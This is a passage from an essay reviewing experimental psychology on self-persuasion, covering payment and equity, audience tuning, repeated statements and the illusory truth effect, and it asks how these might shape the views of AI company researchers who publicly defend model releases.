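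A gap that large (*d* ≈ 1.5) between groups of 11 warrants the same suspicion as the other small experiments in the previous section. Three students also refused to make the $0.50 recording without a chance to retract, while nobody refused the $2.50 version. But if those three had taken part and stayed near the bottom of the scale, the average would still have been about 15, so refusals alone cannot explain the gap.

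*Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution* (Calder, Ross and Insko, 1973) reports an experiment with 108 women in which pay affected attitudes only when the lie harmed the person who believed it. In those cases, small payments changed attitudes more than large ones among women who could refuse to lie, and the reverse was true among women who had to comply.

Researchers proposed most of these many conditions after studies had produced conflicting results. In *Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change*, Schlenker, Leary and colleagues (1980) reviewed the attempts to explain when each pattern occurs and judged them unsuccessful, especially for the cases where more money produced more change. They proposed that the pattern depends instead on whether the payment looks like a bribe. Someone who takes a suspiciously large sum to say something they plainly reject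 looks corrupt. They can look less corrupt by claiming to have partly agreed all along, because the money then doesn't seem to have bought their statement.

Three experiments by Schlenker and colleagues supported this account. It also explains a 1974 result they cite, in which attitudes changed most when the payment was too small or too large for the job, and least when it was in between. However, people in the three experiments changed their attitudes more when they thought they were answering to someone who had watched them. This suggests that at least some of the change was a way of managing appearances and might not have lasted in private.

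The 2024 multi-laboratory replication does not resolve the dispute, because it varied free choice and not the size of the reward. However, its null result for free choice casts doubt on Linder and colleagues' account, which depends on freedom to refuse.

### Commissions and advice

In *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, the economists Chen and Gesche (2016) studied payment in a setting closer to ordinary business. Advisers recommended one of three gambles to a less informed client. Only someone who enjoyed risk for its own sake should have wanted the riskiest gamble. One group of advisers could earn a small bonus by recommending it, and a control group was offered no bonus. Every adviser then picked a gamble for themselves and advised a second client, with no bonus for either.

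*Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, Chen and Gesche's summary for a University of Oxford law blog, gives approximate results:

| | Bonus offered for the first recommendation | No bonus offered |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the riskiest gamble to the first client | More than half | Almost nobody |
| Chose it for themselves | Almost three times the control rate | Slightly under 10 percent |
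| Recommended it to the second client | 30 percent | Almost nobody |

The middle row is the most informative, because an adviser who privately thought the gamble was bad had a financial reason to avoid it. The increase in that row is at most about 18 percentage points, while the bonus had swayed the advice of more than half the group. So if the bonus affected only the choices of the advisers it had swayed, at most about a third of them followed their own advice.

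Chen and Gesche explain this much as Schlenker and colleagues would. Advisers who stopped recommending the risky gamble as soon as the bonus ended would have to admit that money had swayed them, so some preferred to see the gamble as a good one and kept giving bad advice with a clear conscience. Schwardmann and colleagues count this experiment as evidence of self-persuasion, along with a 2020 study by Uri Gneezy and others in which people also advised others to buy inferior products.

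But the experiment does not show that a bigger payment persuades people more. The bonus was small, so a dissonance theorist could also explain the result as an effect of insufficient justification. Almost nobody in the control group recommended the risky gamble, so the groups differed in what they had said as well as in what they had been offered. Festinger and Carlsmith criticised a 1953 experiment for a similar problem, because larger rewards had induced more people to comply. Payment can lead more people to argue for a position even if it weakens the effect of arguing on each of them.

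High pay may well make each speaker less likely to adopt the company's position, yet produce more believers overall because more doubters agree to speak. Suppose that modest pay would persuade 10 doubters to speak and half of them would convince themselves, while high pay would persuade 40 to speak and only a fifth would. The company offering high pay would gain eight believers, and the one offering modest pay would gain five.

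### A fee and a salary

Most of these experiments studied a fee for a single statement. If a company paid a researcher with doubts a large sum for one interview, and the researcher could easily have refused, the experiments with named speakers suggest that the researcher's opinion would change less than after a token payment. If the fee seemed improper, Schlenker and colleagues would expect the opinion to change more. Both predictions rest mainly on small experiments from the 1960s and 1970s, and paying communications staff per interview would be unusual.

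A salary differs from the $20 because it usually doesn't depend on giving the interview. One participant in a November 2025 discussion of Anthropic's pay put its offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. A researcher on that salary who could have declined a podcast without consequences earned nothing extra by accepting. The salary explains why the researcher works there, but it is a poor explanation of why they defended the release that afternoon. High salaries may therefore provide much less of an excuse than the $20 did, and may not protect against self-persuasion as dissonance theory seems to predict. That protection is more plausible for someone whose job description includes speaking, or who expects refusal to harm their career.

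The most sought-after researchers are probably the least able to claim they were pressured into defending their employers. Curi describes them as having great leverage over their employers and wide freedom to post their opinions. Some have openly fought company strategy, so high pay evidently doesn't prevent dissent. But because these dissenters have mostly argued against the company, their behavior is little evidence of how defending it affects the colleagues who do.

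For staff who already agree with their employer, the most relevant evidence is Kiesler and Sakumura's *A Test of a Model for Commitment* (1966). They paid people different amounts to do something consistent with their existing beliefs, then gave everyone a strong argument against those beliefs. Those paid more resisted it less. A generous salary might likewise leave a sincere supporter more open to critics than an unpaid volunteer would be. This is a single experiment, and it did not test whether the original belief had grown stronger.

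### Equity

Many AI company employees also receive equity, meaning shares or rights to buy them, whose value depends on the company's success. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. A public argument followed about whether people in such roles should hold equity.

One critic argued, without accusing anyone of selling out, that people whose work bears on safety should not stand to lose a fortune if that work suggests that training or releasing a model is unsafe. The signs of danger from AI are likely to be ambiguous, and even honourable people are prone to rationalise when they are.

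An Anthropic employee who held equity said they had never noticed themselves thinking about it when they pushed internally for steps that would cost the company money. They thought their social surroundings, their secure and prestigious job and their reluctance to hurt people's feelings biased them far more, and that the shares could fund a great deal of good. Someone else pointed out that people are often unaware of what influences them, so not noticing a bias is weak evidence against it. The employee granted that outsiders had reason to be sceptical but did not change their assessment.

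Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real and could become severe if the company had to consider dropping out of the race to build more advanced AI. He added that employees paid only in cash also have reasons not to make trouble. He decided to take the equity for the time being, partly so that he could donate and partly for his own freedom and family, while trying to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave.

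The critics have the stronger argument about introspection. Chen and Gesche's theory implies that a biased adviser will have a clear conscience, and Schlenker and colleagues found that people who had taken large payments tried harder than onlookers to make the money look legitimate. An employee could sincerely report feeling no pull from equity whether or not it had biased them. The employee's other point, that friends and status matter more, is plausible, but it doesn't make the financial bias any smaller.

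Much of this dispute concerns a bias that doesn't depend on public speaking, since equity gives an engineer who never talks to a journalist the same reason as a spokesperson to hope that the company is acting well. Equity could add to self-persuasion if that hope also makes a spokesperson search harder for favourable arguments, but it is unlikely to serve as an excuse for any one statement. If an employee with $10 million in shares gave an interview that raised the company's value by a thousandth of one percent, they would gain $100. If the company stopped training new models and its value halved as a result, they would lose $5 million. The employee therefore has a strong reason to want what they said in the interview to be true, but little reason to think that they said it for the money.

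Equity is therefore more like the commissions in the experiments than the $20 payment, so it is more likely to strengthen belief in the company's position than to weaken it. The evidence that this prediction applies to equity is very thin. Chen and Gesche's advisers could earn one small bonus for one recommendation about a gamble, and none of these experiments gave people a lasting stake in an organisation they worked for and believed in.

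## Experiments on fitting a message to its audience

In the experiments described so far, someone else chose the position and the speaker had to find arguments for it. In audience tuning, speakers slant the message themselves to suit the listener. Psychologists studying the saying-is-believing effect test whether these speakers come to believe the slanted version.

### The standard experiment

E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes ran the first of these experiments in 1978, and later researchers have changed the procedure very little. A participant reads a short essay about a stranger, often called Michael, and is asked to describe him without naming him. The description is for a listener, usually fictitious, who is said to know Michael and has to pick him out of a group. The experimenter mentions in passing to some participants that the listener likes Michael, and to others that the listener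 doesn't. The participant writes the message, does something unrelated for a while, and then tries to write out the original essay as exactly as possible.

The essay describes behaviour that could be a strength or a fault. In a passage that Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff quote in a 2021 review, Michael finishes whatever he has decided to do, however long or hard it is, and "only rarely does he change his mind", even when he probably should. Participants who believe the listener likes Michael tend to call him persistent, and those who believe the listener dislikes him tend to call him stubborn. Someone in the second group who later tries to reproduce the essay might write that Michael never listens to anyone, although the essay doesn't say that.

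According to Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll's *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (2005), Higgins and Rholes found this bias even when they waited two weeks before first asking participants to recall the essay. The key control group also learned the listener's opinion and expected to write a message, but never wrote it and showed no bias. Writing the message therefore seemed to change people's memories, because knowing the listener's opinion while reading the essay was not enough to bias them.

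### Being understood, and by whom

People who have written "stubborn" may simply remember the word later. Echterhoff and colleagues tested this with 65 students at the University of Cologne, who described Michael to a listener called Armin. Ten minutes after the students finished writing, the experimenter told some of them that Armin had identified Michael and the others that he had not. In a second experiment, 66 students got no such feedback. Some believed that Armin was a fellow student, and others believed that he was a trainee hairdresser, whom they would see as less like themselves.

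Students tuned their messages in every condition. Coders who did not know which condition a student was in then rated how favourable each student's memory of Michael was, from −5 to +5:

| Listener | Said to like Michael | Said to dislike Michael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified Michael | 0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| Failed to identify Michael | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Fellow student | 0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
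| Trainee hairdresser | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Echterhoff and colleagues report effect sizes of *d* = 1.23 when Armin had identified Michael and 1.21 when Armin was a fellow student. In the first experiment, the students heard whether Armin had succeeded only after they had written their messages, so remembering the written words alone cannot explain the result. In the second, the more students trusted Armin's judgement of other people, the more biased their memories were.

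But each average in the table comes from only about 16 people. The half-point gap for the trainee hairdresser may have been real but too small to distinguish from chance in groups of that size. The tests of whether the gaps differed gave *p*-values of about 0.02 and 0.04, which is moderate evidence that they did. It is safer to conclude that memory bias is weaker after speaking to an outsider than that it disappears.

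The 2021 review also describes a 2008 experiment on speakers who slanted their messages for other reasons. The experimenters offered some speakers money to suit the listener and told others to have fun by exaggerating. Messages to approving and disapproving listeners differed by 2.1 points on the same scale in the standard condition, 4.2 with money and 8.4 with exaggeration. Yet only the standard condition produced biased memories. A spokesperson who knowingly puts on a performance may therefore be less likely to be self-persuaded than one who sincerely wants to reach an understanding with the interviewer.

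That protection may be incomplete. In a 2002 experiment by Alexander Todorov, an explicit instruction to suit the listener removed the bias from people's impressions of the stranger, but not from their memories. People who know why they slanted a message may be able to correct their opinion but not their memory of the facts.

### Expert and divided audiences

An outsider can still influence a speaker who has a reason to trust the outsider's judgement. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins (2017) had German students describe someone to a Turkish listener. The students' memories were biased towards the listener's opinion when the person they described was also Turkish, which made the listener seem better placed to judge. The bias also appeared when the audience was three Turkish people who all agreed.

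A high-status audience seems to have little influence on a speaker's memory if it lacks relevant knowledge. Knausenberger, Wagner and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic authority in communication effects on memory*, gave people ambiguous information about whether biofuel is useful. Speakers' memories moved towards their audience's opinion when the audience was an expert on the topic, but not when it was a lay person or a high-status expert in another field.

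Spokespeople often have to address audiences that disagree with each other. In *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022) asked 151 Columbia University students to write two messages about a stranger described in an essay, one to a listener who liked him and one to a listener who disliked him. The students then learned that only one listener had identified him. They remembered him more favourably when that was the listener who liked him, with average scores of 0.66 against −0.01, an effect size of about 0.43. The order in which they wrote the messages made no significant difference. When 109 of the students tried to recall the essay again a week later, the bias had gone.

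In an earlier experiment that Pinelli and colleagues describe, people spoke 15 minutes apart to two listeners with opposing views, and a week later their own attitudes leaned towards the second listener's view. In a 2020 experiment on memory, neither the first nor the second listener had more influence, so it is unclear whether the latest audience matters most.

It is also unclear whether the Columbia result shows self-persuasion at all. Every student had written both a favourable and an unfavourable message, so writing one side's case could not explain the difference. The tone of the message to the successful listener did not explain it statistically either. Students may have given more weight to the opinion of the listener who had proved reliable. Pinelli and colleagues quote other researchers in the field who think that a trusted listener can bias someone's memory even if that person never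 produces a message. This qualifies the lesson of the 1978 control group, because people who seem to have come to believe their own words may partly be believing their listener.

### The 2025 and 2026 experiments

*The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (2025) reports an experiment with 70 students at Tianjin Normal University in China. Each student described one person to a listener by typing online and another person face to face. Both the messages and the later memories followed the listener's opinion. The published statistics convert to a *d* of about 2.7 for the messages and 5.5 for the memories. An effect of 5.5 would mean that the two groups hardly overlapped, and it is odd that the memories were more slanted than the messages that supposedly slanted them. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

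The paper concludes that a disapproving listener biases memory more online and an approving one more in person, but it measures bias as distance from zero. Judging from the published averages, students with an approving listener and those with a disapproving one differed by about 3.9 points in both settings. Students seem to have remembered people more kindly after talking face to face, whatever the listener thought, and the listener's attitude seems to have influenced them about as much online as in person.

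*If you agree with me, it must be true* (Masi, Lamers and Echterhoff, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,342 people in total. Participants chose between pairs of job applicants and learned whether a partner, in fact a computer program, had made the same choices. Those whose partner agreed later attributed good qualities more consistently to the applicants they had chosen. The first two experiments were large enough to have a good chance of detecting effects of 0.35 and 0.30, which makes them more sensitive than most work in this field. However, the experiments tested whether agreement strengthens a judgement people have already made, and no participant had to fit a message to an audience.

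Nobody appears to have published a large, preregistered replication of the saying-is-believing effect. In *Communication In Pairs*, Doege, Echterhoff and colleagues (2026) preregistered a large experiment in which pairs talked freely about ambiguous pictures, but it tested whether thinking more abstractly helps people reach a shared view. They found no evidence that it does.

Researchers have found the saying-is-believing effect many times and in several countries, which is better support than a single famous experiment. But Higgins or Echterhoff co-wrote most of the studies described here, and many used small groups. The Columbia experiment was larger than the two in Cologne and found an effect about a third the size, although asking people to write two opposing messages may have weakened it. Given the results when 39 laboratories repeated an induced-compliance experiment, the true effect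 is probably well below 1.2.

### From strangers to policies

Participants had no opinion of Michael before they heard what the listener thought, whereas most researchers who defend a release already have a view of it. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) ran the closest test with people who already had a view, reported in *Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain*. They recruited 96 women who all favoured legalising marijuana. Each heard a neutral speech on the subject and summarised it for a partner who had said she was for or against legalisation.

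When about 12 minutes of other recordings separated the speech from the summary, the summaries leaned towards the partner's view, and so did the women's own opinions afterwards. In another experiment with 96 women, the summaries were again slanted, but opinions did not reliably change. Even in the first experiment, the women who slanted their summaries most were not consistently the ones whose opinions moved most. Manis and colleagues therefore thought the partner's stated opinion had probably influenced the women directly.

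This gives little reason to expect one friendly conversation to change a settled view on AI policy. A conversation could more plausibly affect how a researcher interprets new evidence, because the researcher may not yet have decided what it means. For example, if a model refused 97 percent of dangerous requests in tests before its release, one person could call its safeguards robust and another could call them leaky, much as Michael could be described as persistent or stubborn.

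Studying the evidence before learning the audience's opinion may not stop speakers' own views from shifting. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* cites a 1990 experiment in which speakers read about a stranger and only then learned the listener's opinion of that person. They still tailored their descriptions to the listener, and their own impressions of the stranger shifted too.

### One release explained to three audiences

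Suppose the researcher is still unsure what to make of the 97 percent and has to explain it to a friendly podcast host, a sceptical legislator and some colleagues.

The host admires the company, so the researcher will probably stress how robust the safeguards are. The researcher also wants to get on with the host. In *Relational Motives Driving Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, people tuned their messages and later misremembered the facts only when they wanted to deal with the listener. If the host then shows they understood by summing up the point correctly, the researcher may come to remember the test results as more reassuring than they were. This is less likely if the host is charming but knows little about AI.

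People listening at home may also affect the researcher's own views, if the researcher thinks of them as a group with one opinion. In *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, Liang, Lin and Souma (2021) had 57 Japanese students describe a laptop to a group of six. When the group seemed united and trustworthy, students adjusted their messages to suit it, and their own impressions shifted in the same direction.

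Tuning the message to the legislator would mean saying more about the 3 percent of requests that got through. Any resulting change in the researcher's view would be towards the legislator's doubts and away from the company's position. But a researcher who sees the legislator as a hostile outsider may make these concessions out of politeness and keep the same view. Hearing from an aide that the testimony was clear might not change that. In *Adjusting shared reality*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins found no bias with an out-group listener when the experimenter reported that the message had succeeded.

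A committee whose members all agree and clearly understand the technology would influence the researcher more, and might leave them more worried about the release. If the researcher argues back instead of adapting, the experiments on arguing for a side are a better guide than these.

Colleagues are likely to have the largest effect, because the researcher belongs to their group and trusts their expertise. A safety team alarmed by the 3 percent could make the researcher more worried, while a product team eager to launch could make them more confident. The findings of Masi and colleagues suggest that the researcher's reading of the results will become firmer if coworkers then agree with it. Everyday conversations inside the company could therefore shape the researcher's view more than the podcast does, even though only the podcast is public.

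If all three conversations are in the same week, the Columbia experiment suggests that the researcher's memory will lean towards whichever audience seemed to understand them, which is more likely to be the host or the colleagues than the legislator. The bias had disappeared a week later in the experiment, but the students had no further contact with their listeners, whereas the researcher will keep working with the same colleagues.

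## Defending and repeating a view one already holds

Most of the experiments described so far studied people who initially disagreed with what they were asked to say or had no opinion. Arguing for a release cannot convert a researcher who already supports it, so any self-persuasion must take another form.

The researcher's view might become more extreme, moving from "probably a good decision" to "clearly a good decision", or they might become more certain of the same view. These changes are different because a person can be quite sure that a policy is only slightly better than the alternative. People who are more certain of a view are more likely to act on it, keep it for a long time and resist arguments against it. A spokesperson might therefore hold the same opinion as before but respond less to evidence that the release had gone badly.

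Psychologists have studied this case much less than the other one, as Abeywickrama (2020) points out in *Pro-Attitudinal Advocacy, Depolarization, and Communicative Intentions*.

### Thinking up arguments for one's own side

People can make their own opinions more extreme just by thinking silently about the subject. In experiments that Abraham Tesser and colleagues ran in the 1970s, people gave their opinion of a person or an object and then briefly thought about that person or object. Their opinions usually became more extreme, probably because most of what came to mind fitted the opinion they already had.

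More thinking did not always produce more extreme opinions. In later studies that Abeywickrama reviews, people who thought for one minute were more likely to become moderate than people who thought for three. Moderation became more common again at five minutes, probably because people had run out of supporting points and lost confidence in the ones they were still producing.

Thinking of one's own arguments for a rule also seems to make the rule more important to people in a way that reading other people's arguments does not. In *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing*, Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment on a rule about socially desirable behaviour. People were more likely to follow the rule if they had either read arguments for it or thought of their own, but only those who had thought of their own rated the rule as more important than a control group did.

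A spokesperson's arguments are aimed at other people, which may also affect how much they persuade the spokesperson. *Self-Generated Persuasion* (Briñol, McCaslin and Petty, 2012) reports four studies in which people tried to convince either themselves or someone else. People arguing against their own view persuaded themselves more when they aimed the arguments at themselves, while people arguing for a view they already held persuaded themselves more when they aimed the arguments at someone else. Briñol and colleagues attribute both results to effort. In their account, people put little effort into convincing themselves of something they already believe because they expect it to be easy, but they work harder to convince someone else because they expect that to be more difficult.

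Company researchers who speak in public usually defend their own view and try to convince others, the two conditions that produced more change in people who already agreed. However, these studies compared two ways of arguing, so they do not show how much a spokesperson's views would change relative to those of a colleague who never argued.

Hard work can also backfire if the arguments are difficult to find. According to *Helping made easy*, asking people for two arguments in favour of helping others increased their willingness to help more than asking them for ten did. Two are easy to think of, but someone struggling to reach ten may take the difficulty as a sign that the case is weak. This is compatible with the results on effort if working hard produces better arguments and running out of them lowers confidence. A researcher with three polished points might then end up more convinced than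 a colleague who tried to list every argument for the release.

Other people's opinions also affect confidence. In a 2001 study by Gordijn and colleagues, which Abeywickrama describes, people who argued for their own view were more likely to become moderate if they had been told that most people disagreed with them. AI company staff may encounter both agreement from colleagues and disagreement from much of the public. The study does not show which would influence them more.

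Expertise may offer some protection against self-persuasion. Abeywickrama also describes a 1989 study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, in which people wrote down reasons for their opinions of political candidates. Their opinions shifted to match the reasons they happened to give, but only if they knew little about the candidates. AI researchers know a great deal about how models work, so their opinions on that should be fairly stable. But whether releasing a model early makes society safer is as much a question about politics and institutions as about engineering, and many researchers may know no more about it than other educated people.

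### When writing a defence lowers confidence

Preparing a defence could also show people that they have less to say than they thought. Fisher and Keil (2014), in *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, tested this with American adults recruited online. Participants first rated how well they could justify their position on each of 20 controversial topics, such as capital punishment and the existence of God, from 1 (very poorly) to 7 (very well). They had no time to work out any arguments before giving these ratings. They then wrote the best case they could for their position on four of the topics, without looking anything up, and rated themselves again.

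Their ratings fell from 4.40 to 3.72. Fisher and Keil repeated the procedure with several changes, and the ratings fell every time:

| Task | People analysed | Rating before writing | Rating after writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for own position | 95 | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Argue for own position to a named audience | 85 | 4.08 | 3.35 |
| List points for and against | 54 | 3.78 | 2.86 |
| Argue for the opposing position | 68 | 3.78 | 3.06 |
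| Argue for own position after writing the opposing case | 53 | 4.20 | 3.47 |

The fall was about as large when people argued for the other side as when they argued for their own, so it seems to come from trying to put an argument into words.

These numbers measure how well people thought they could justify a position, and nobody asked them whether they still held it. A person can discover that they argue badly for capital punishment and still support it as firmly as before. Even the lower ratings were too high. Other people recruited in the same way gave 36 of the arguments an average rating of 3.31, compared with the writers' own average of 4.03.

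Writers who cared more about a topic rated their arguments more highly, both before and after writing, but the judges did not find those arguments reliably better. This is a reason to expect less self-correction from AI company staff, many of whom care a great deal about whether their employer is doing the right thing. Staff also have help that the people in these studies lacked. A communications team that supplies facts and anticipates objections will fill some of the gaps that a researcher working alone would have noticed.

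*Meta-Cognition Predicts Attitude Depolarization and Intentions to Engage With the Opposition* describes two studies that measured the opinion itself, and reports that some people became less extreme after arguing for their own view. In the first study, with 276 people, those who had little confidence in their attempt were more likely to become moderate. In the second, with 495 people, the link between confidence and extremity depended on how much people generally enjoyed thinking hard, but not on what the audience thought.

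People who were already wavering could have produced weaker arguments and also been more willing to moderate their views, so low confidence may not have caused the moderation. Experiments that changed confidence directly make a causal role more plausible. In work by Joshua Clarkson and colleagues that Abeywickrama cites, false feedback raised people's confidence in the thoughts they had just listed. Those whose thoughts had mostly gone against their own opinion then became less extreme. Confidence seems to give more weight to whatever a person has just been thinking, and most people defending their employer would have been thinking of arguments in its favour.

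A spokesperson who struggles through a first interview could therefore hold a milder opinion afterward. But companies are unlikely to keep sending someone who performs badly, so the people who appear most often will tend to be those who felt that their arguments worked.

### Committing to a view in public

A podcast interview stays online under the researcher's name, so even a researcher who thought of no new arguments while preparing for it might find it harder to change their mind afterwards.

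In the classic experiment on this, published by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard in 1955, students judged the lengths of lines while hearing other people give plainly wrong answers. Those who had first written down their own answers went along with the wrong ones much less than those who had written nothing. Writing on a pad that students then wiped clean had a weaker effect than writing on paper.

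Commitment helped people in this experiment because the answers they stuck to were usually right. The experiment shows only that they held out against pressure, not that writing an answer down made them surer of what they saw.

Fisher and Keil cite a 1969 experiment by Jellison and Mills that comes closer to self-persuasion. People's opinions became more extreme after they had committed to expressing them publicly. Similarly, the opinions of Greenwald's students moved once they knew which side they would argue. Agreeing to an interview may therefore start to affect a researcher's opinions before the interview takes place.

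The psychologist Charles Kiesler thought of commitment as whatever ties people to what they have done. In his view, acting in line with a belief does not necessarily strengthen the belief, but it should make it harder to change. This fits Kiesler and Sakumura's finding that people who were paid less for acting on their beliefs were better at resisting a later attack on those beliefs.

People who publicly defend a controversial release can expect such arguments. In experiments on resisting persuasion, people who had argued against a strong attack on their opinion became more certain of it than people who had argued against a weak one, even though the two groups' opinions ended up about the same. Surviving a serious challenge apparently reassured them. The audience-tuning experiments suggested that a hostile listener would do little to shift a speaker's view, but the resistance experiments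 suggest that a hostile interviewer could still leave a researcher more certain, if the researcher felt they had answered well.

An audience may matter less than this evidence suggests. Abeywickrama describes a 2014 meta-analysis in which Kim, Allen and colleagues combined 230 studies of people arguing against their own view. Arguing had a modest average effect (a correlation of 0.23, or a *d* of about 0.47). Making the case to an audience rather than in private had no significant effect on its own. However, the people in those studies disagreed with what they were saying and may have felt little attachment to it afterwards, so the result might not hold for someone who believed what they said.

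### Stating the same view again and again

Spokespeople give much the same answers in interview after interview. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, tested whether repetition alone makes a view more extreme.

In the first study, 150 students answered questions about 15 political issues, including nuclear power and capital punishment. Each student gave an opinion on some issues once, on others three or five times, and on others not at all. Half of the students marked their opinions on a nine-point scale, while the other half chose between two words, such as "good" and "bad". Everyone then rated the issues on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support".

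Students who had chosen between two words held more extreme opinions on the issues they had answered more often. Repetition made no difference for students who had used the nine-point scale. Downing and colleagues think these students remembered roughly where they had put their mark and put it there again. However, the difference between the two groups was not clear, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

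Choosing between "good" and "bad" also forces people with no opinion to pick a side. In the second study, 61 students instead said aloud how they felt about each issue, in their own words, and the instructions told them that they could be neutral. They had about nine seconds each time an issue came up. The next table shows how far their later ratings were from the middle of the scale, where 14 was the furthest possible:

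| Times the student had stated a view | Average distance from neutral |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.98 |
| 1 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 8.20 |
| 5 | 9.08 |

Stating a view once had no apparent effect, but stating it five times made ratings more extreme by 1.10 points, about 8 percent of the available range. The trend was statistically significant, and it became clearer when Downing and colleagues allowed for how extreme each student's first statement had been.

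The recordings suggest how this happened. As students came back to an issue, their statements became slightly more extreme and included less explanation. Both trends narrowly missed statistical significance, and the raters could sometimes tell that a student was repeating themselves, which may have affected their ratings. Still, the pattern is familiar. Someone who first says that they support nuclear power if the waste problem can be solved may, by the fifth time, say only that they support it. Downing and colleagues propose that people come to associate the topic with the short version and then base their rating on it.

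Downing and colleagues tried to show that the process was not specific to opinions. In a third study, 55 students saw Chinese characters in colours ranging from red through purple to blue and named the colour each time. Later they remembered the characters they had seen most often as closer to pure red or pure blue. The researchers warn against relying too heavily on the comparison, since the students were learning the colour of something new, whereas people asked about capital punishment usually have an opinion already.

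They also considered a simpler explanation, that people may infer they feel strongly about something if their opinion comes to mind quickly. Students gave their opinion faster on issues they had already discussed, but the data from the first two studies did not clearly favour either account.

The ratings might also have changed without any change of opinion. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact*, considers the possibility that repetition makes people more confident and that they express that confidence by marking a more extreme point on an ambiguous scale. If so, the result would be weaker evidence that opinions became more extreme, but greater confidence would still matter in someone who advises a company on whether to release a model.

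Two earlier studies found no effect of repetition on how extreme people's views were. In Powell and Fazio's study, students used numbered scales throughout, and the other study compared groups of only nine people. Downing and colleagues took their final ratings in the same session and suspect that the effect fades. Brauer et al. (1995) followed up by studying repetition in group discussions, where people also hear what others think.

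For a spokesperson, the most important effect of repeating a view may be the loss of its qualifications. A careful researcher might at first say that early release is right for this model, given these test results and the safeguards in place. Interviewers prefer short answers, and after twenty interviews the researcher may have stopped mentioning the conditions. If the researcher then also thinks of the policy without them, they may be slower to notice when a later model fails one.

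### Hearing a claim again and again

Separate research looks at people who encounter the same statement more than once. In 1977, Lynn Hasher and colleagues had students rate how likely various trivia statements were to be true, in several sessions over some weeks. Some statements appeared in every session and others were new. Students came to rate the repeated statements as truer than the new ones, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that people take in a familiar statement more easily and treat that ease as a sign of truth.

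The illusory truth effect is well supported but small. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, it estimated the effect at 0.37 on a measure nearly identical to *d* (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The 39-laboratory replication found an effect of similar size for writing an essay, although the two figures measure different things.

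Each repetition of a statement adds less to people's belief in it. EBSCO's reference article *Illusory truth effect* covers research in which people saw statements up to 27 times. Belief rose most the second time they saw a statement, and later repetitions added only a little. If the same holds for company messages, hearing one twice would give an employee much of the increase in belief that repetition can produce.

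Udry and Barber (2024) conclude in their review, *The illusory truth effect*, that repetition increases belief even in implausible claims and in claims that contradict what people already know. Researchers disagree about why. Lisa Fazio and colleagues proposed that people rely on familiarity first and use their knowledge only when familiarity doesn't settle the question. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports two experiments, with 324 people in total, that favour the reverse order, in which people turn to familiarity when their knowledge doesn't settle the question.

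If the newer account is right, an AI researcher should be hard to mislead about how a model was trained, however often someone repeats the error. Their knowledge would protect them much less from a claim such as "releasing models gradually gives society time to adapt", because nobody knows for certain whether it is true.

In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found that people rated repeated advertising claims as truer, but not if they had concentrated on accuracy when they first saw them. Researchers check claims for a living and may do so when they first hear a company's argument, but they may be less critical of a phrase that a trusted colleague uses in a meeting.

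Most of these experiments repeated trivia word for word within a single session, whereas companies mostly defend judgements about policy. A 1989 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues is usually cited as evidence that repetition makes opinions seem truer, but its result fell short of statistical significance. Later experiments did find this effect, but not when people first had to decide whether each statement was a fact or an opinion.

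### Speakers who repeat their own lines

People in illusory truth experiments read or hear what someone else has written. Speakers, by contrast, choose their own words, usually believe them already, and hear themselves say them. Repetition could therefore affect speakers more, or it could affect them less because they know that a phrase is familiar only from their own use of it.

There is very little evidence on this. The closest is the second study by Downing and colleagues, in which students repeated their own views aloud, but they saw the issue on a screen just before each statement. Seeing the words "nuclear power" five times would have prompted them to think about it five times, and Tesser's experiments suggest that thinking alone might have been enough. A better test would randomly assign people who support a policy to give the same short defence of it several times, listen to a recording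 of themselves giving it once, or do something unrelated. It would then measure their opinion and certainty some weeks later.

The distinction between hearing an argument and saying it matters for AI companies because staff hear the company's arguments at work whether or not they speak in public. If belief increases from hearing them, spokespeople and other staff should be affected about equally, and keeping a researcher off podcasts would make little difference to the researcher's beliefs. If saying them matters more, the company's best-known defenders would gradually become surer than colleagues who started with the same opinion.

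The effects could also change over time. While drafting a first defence, a researcher may notice gaps in the argument and lose some confidence, as the people in Fisher and Keil's studies did. By the tenth interview, they are no longer drafting, and they answer quickly and in fewer words. They would then have few occasions to revisit their earlier doubts unless an interviewer asked about them. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test this.

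## Negotiators and debaters given a side at random

Most people in the experiments described so far had no opponent and gained little by arguing well. Company spokespeople often have both an opponent and something to gain, as do negotiators and competitive debaters. Economists have studied negotiators and debaters who were assigned a side at random.

### A lawsuit with one case file

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had pairs of students negotiate over a lawsuit. One student played a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident, and the other played the driver. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, writes that both students read the same 27 pages of testimony, abridged from a real case in Texas, and that each knew the other had read them. They also knew that a judge had seen the same material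 and made a ruling.

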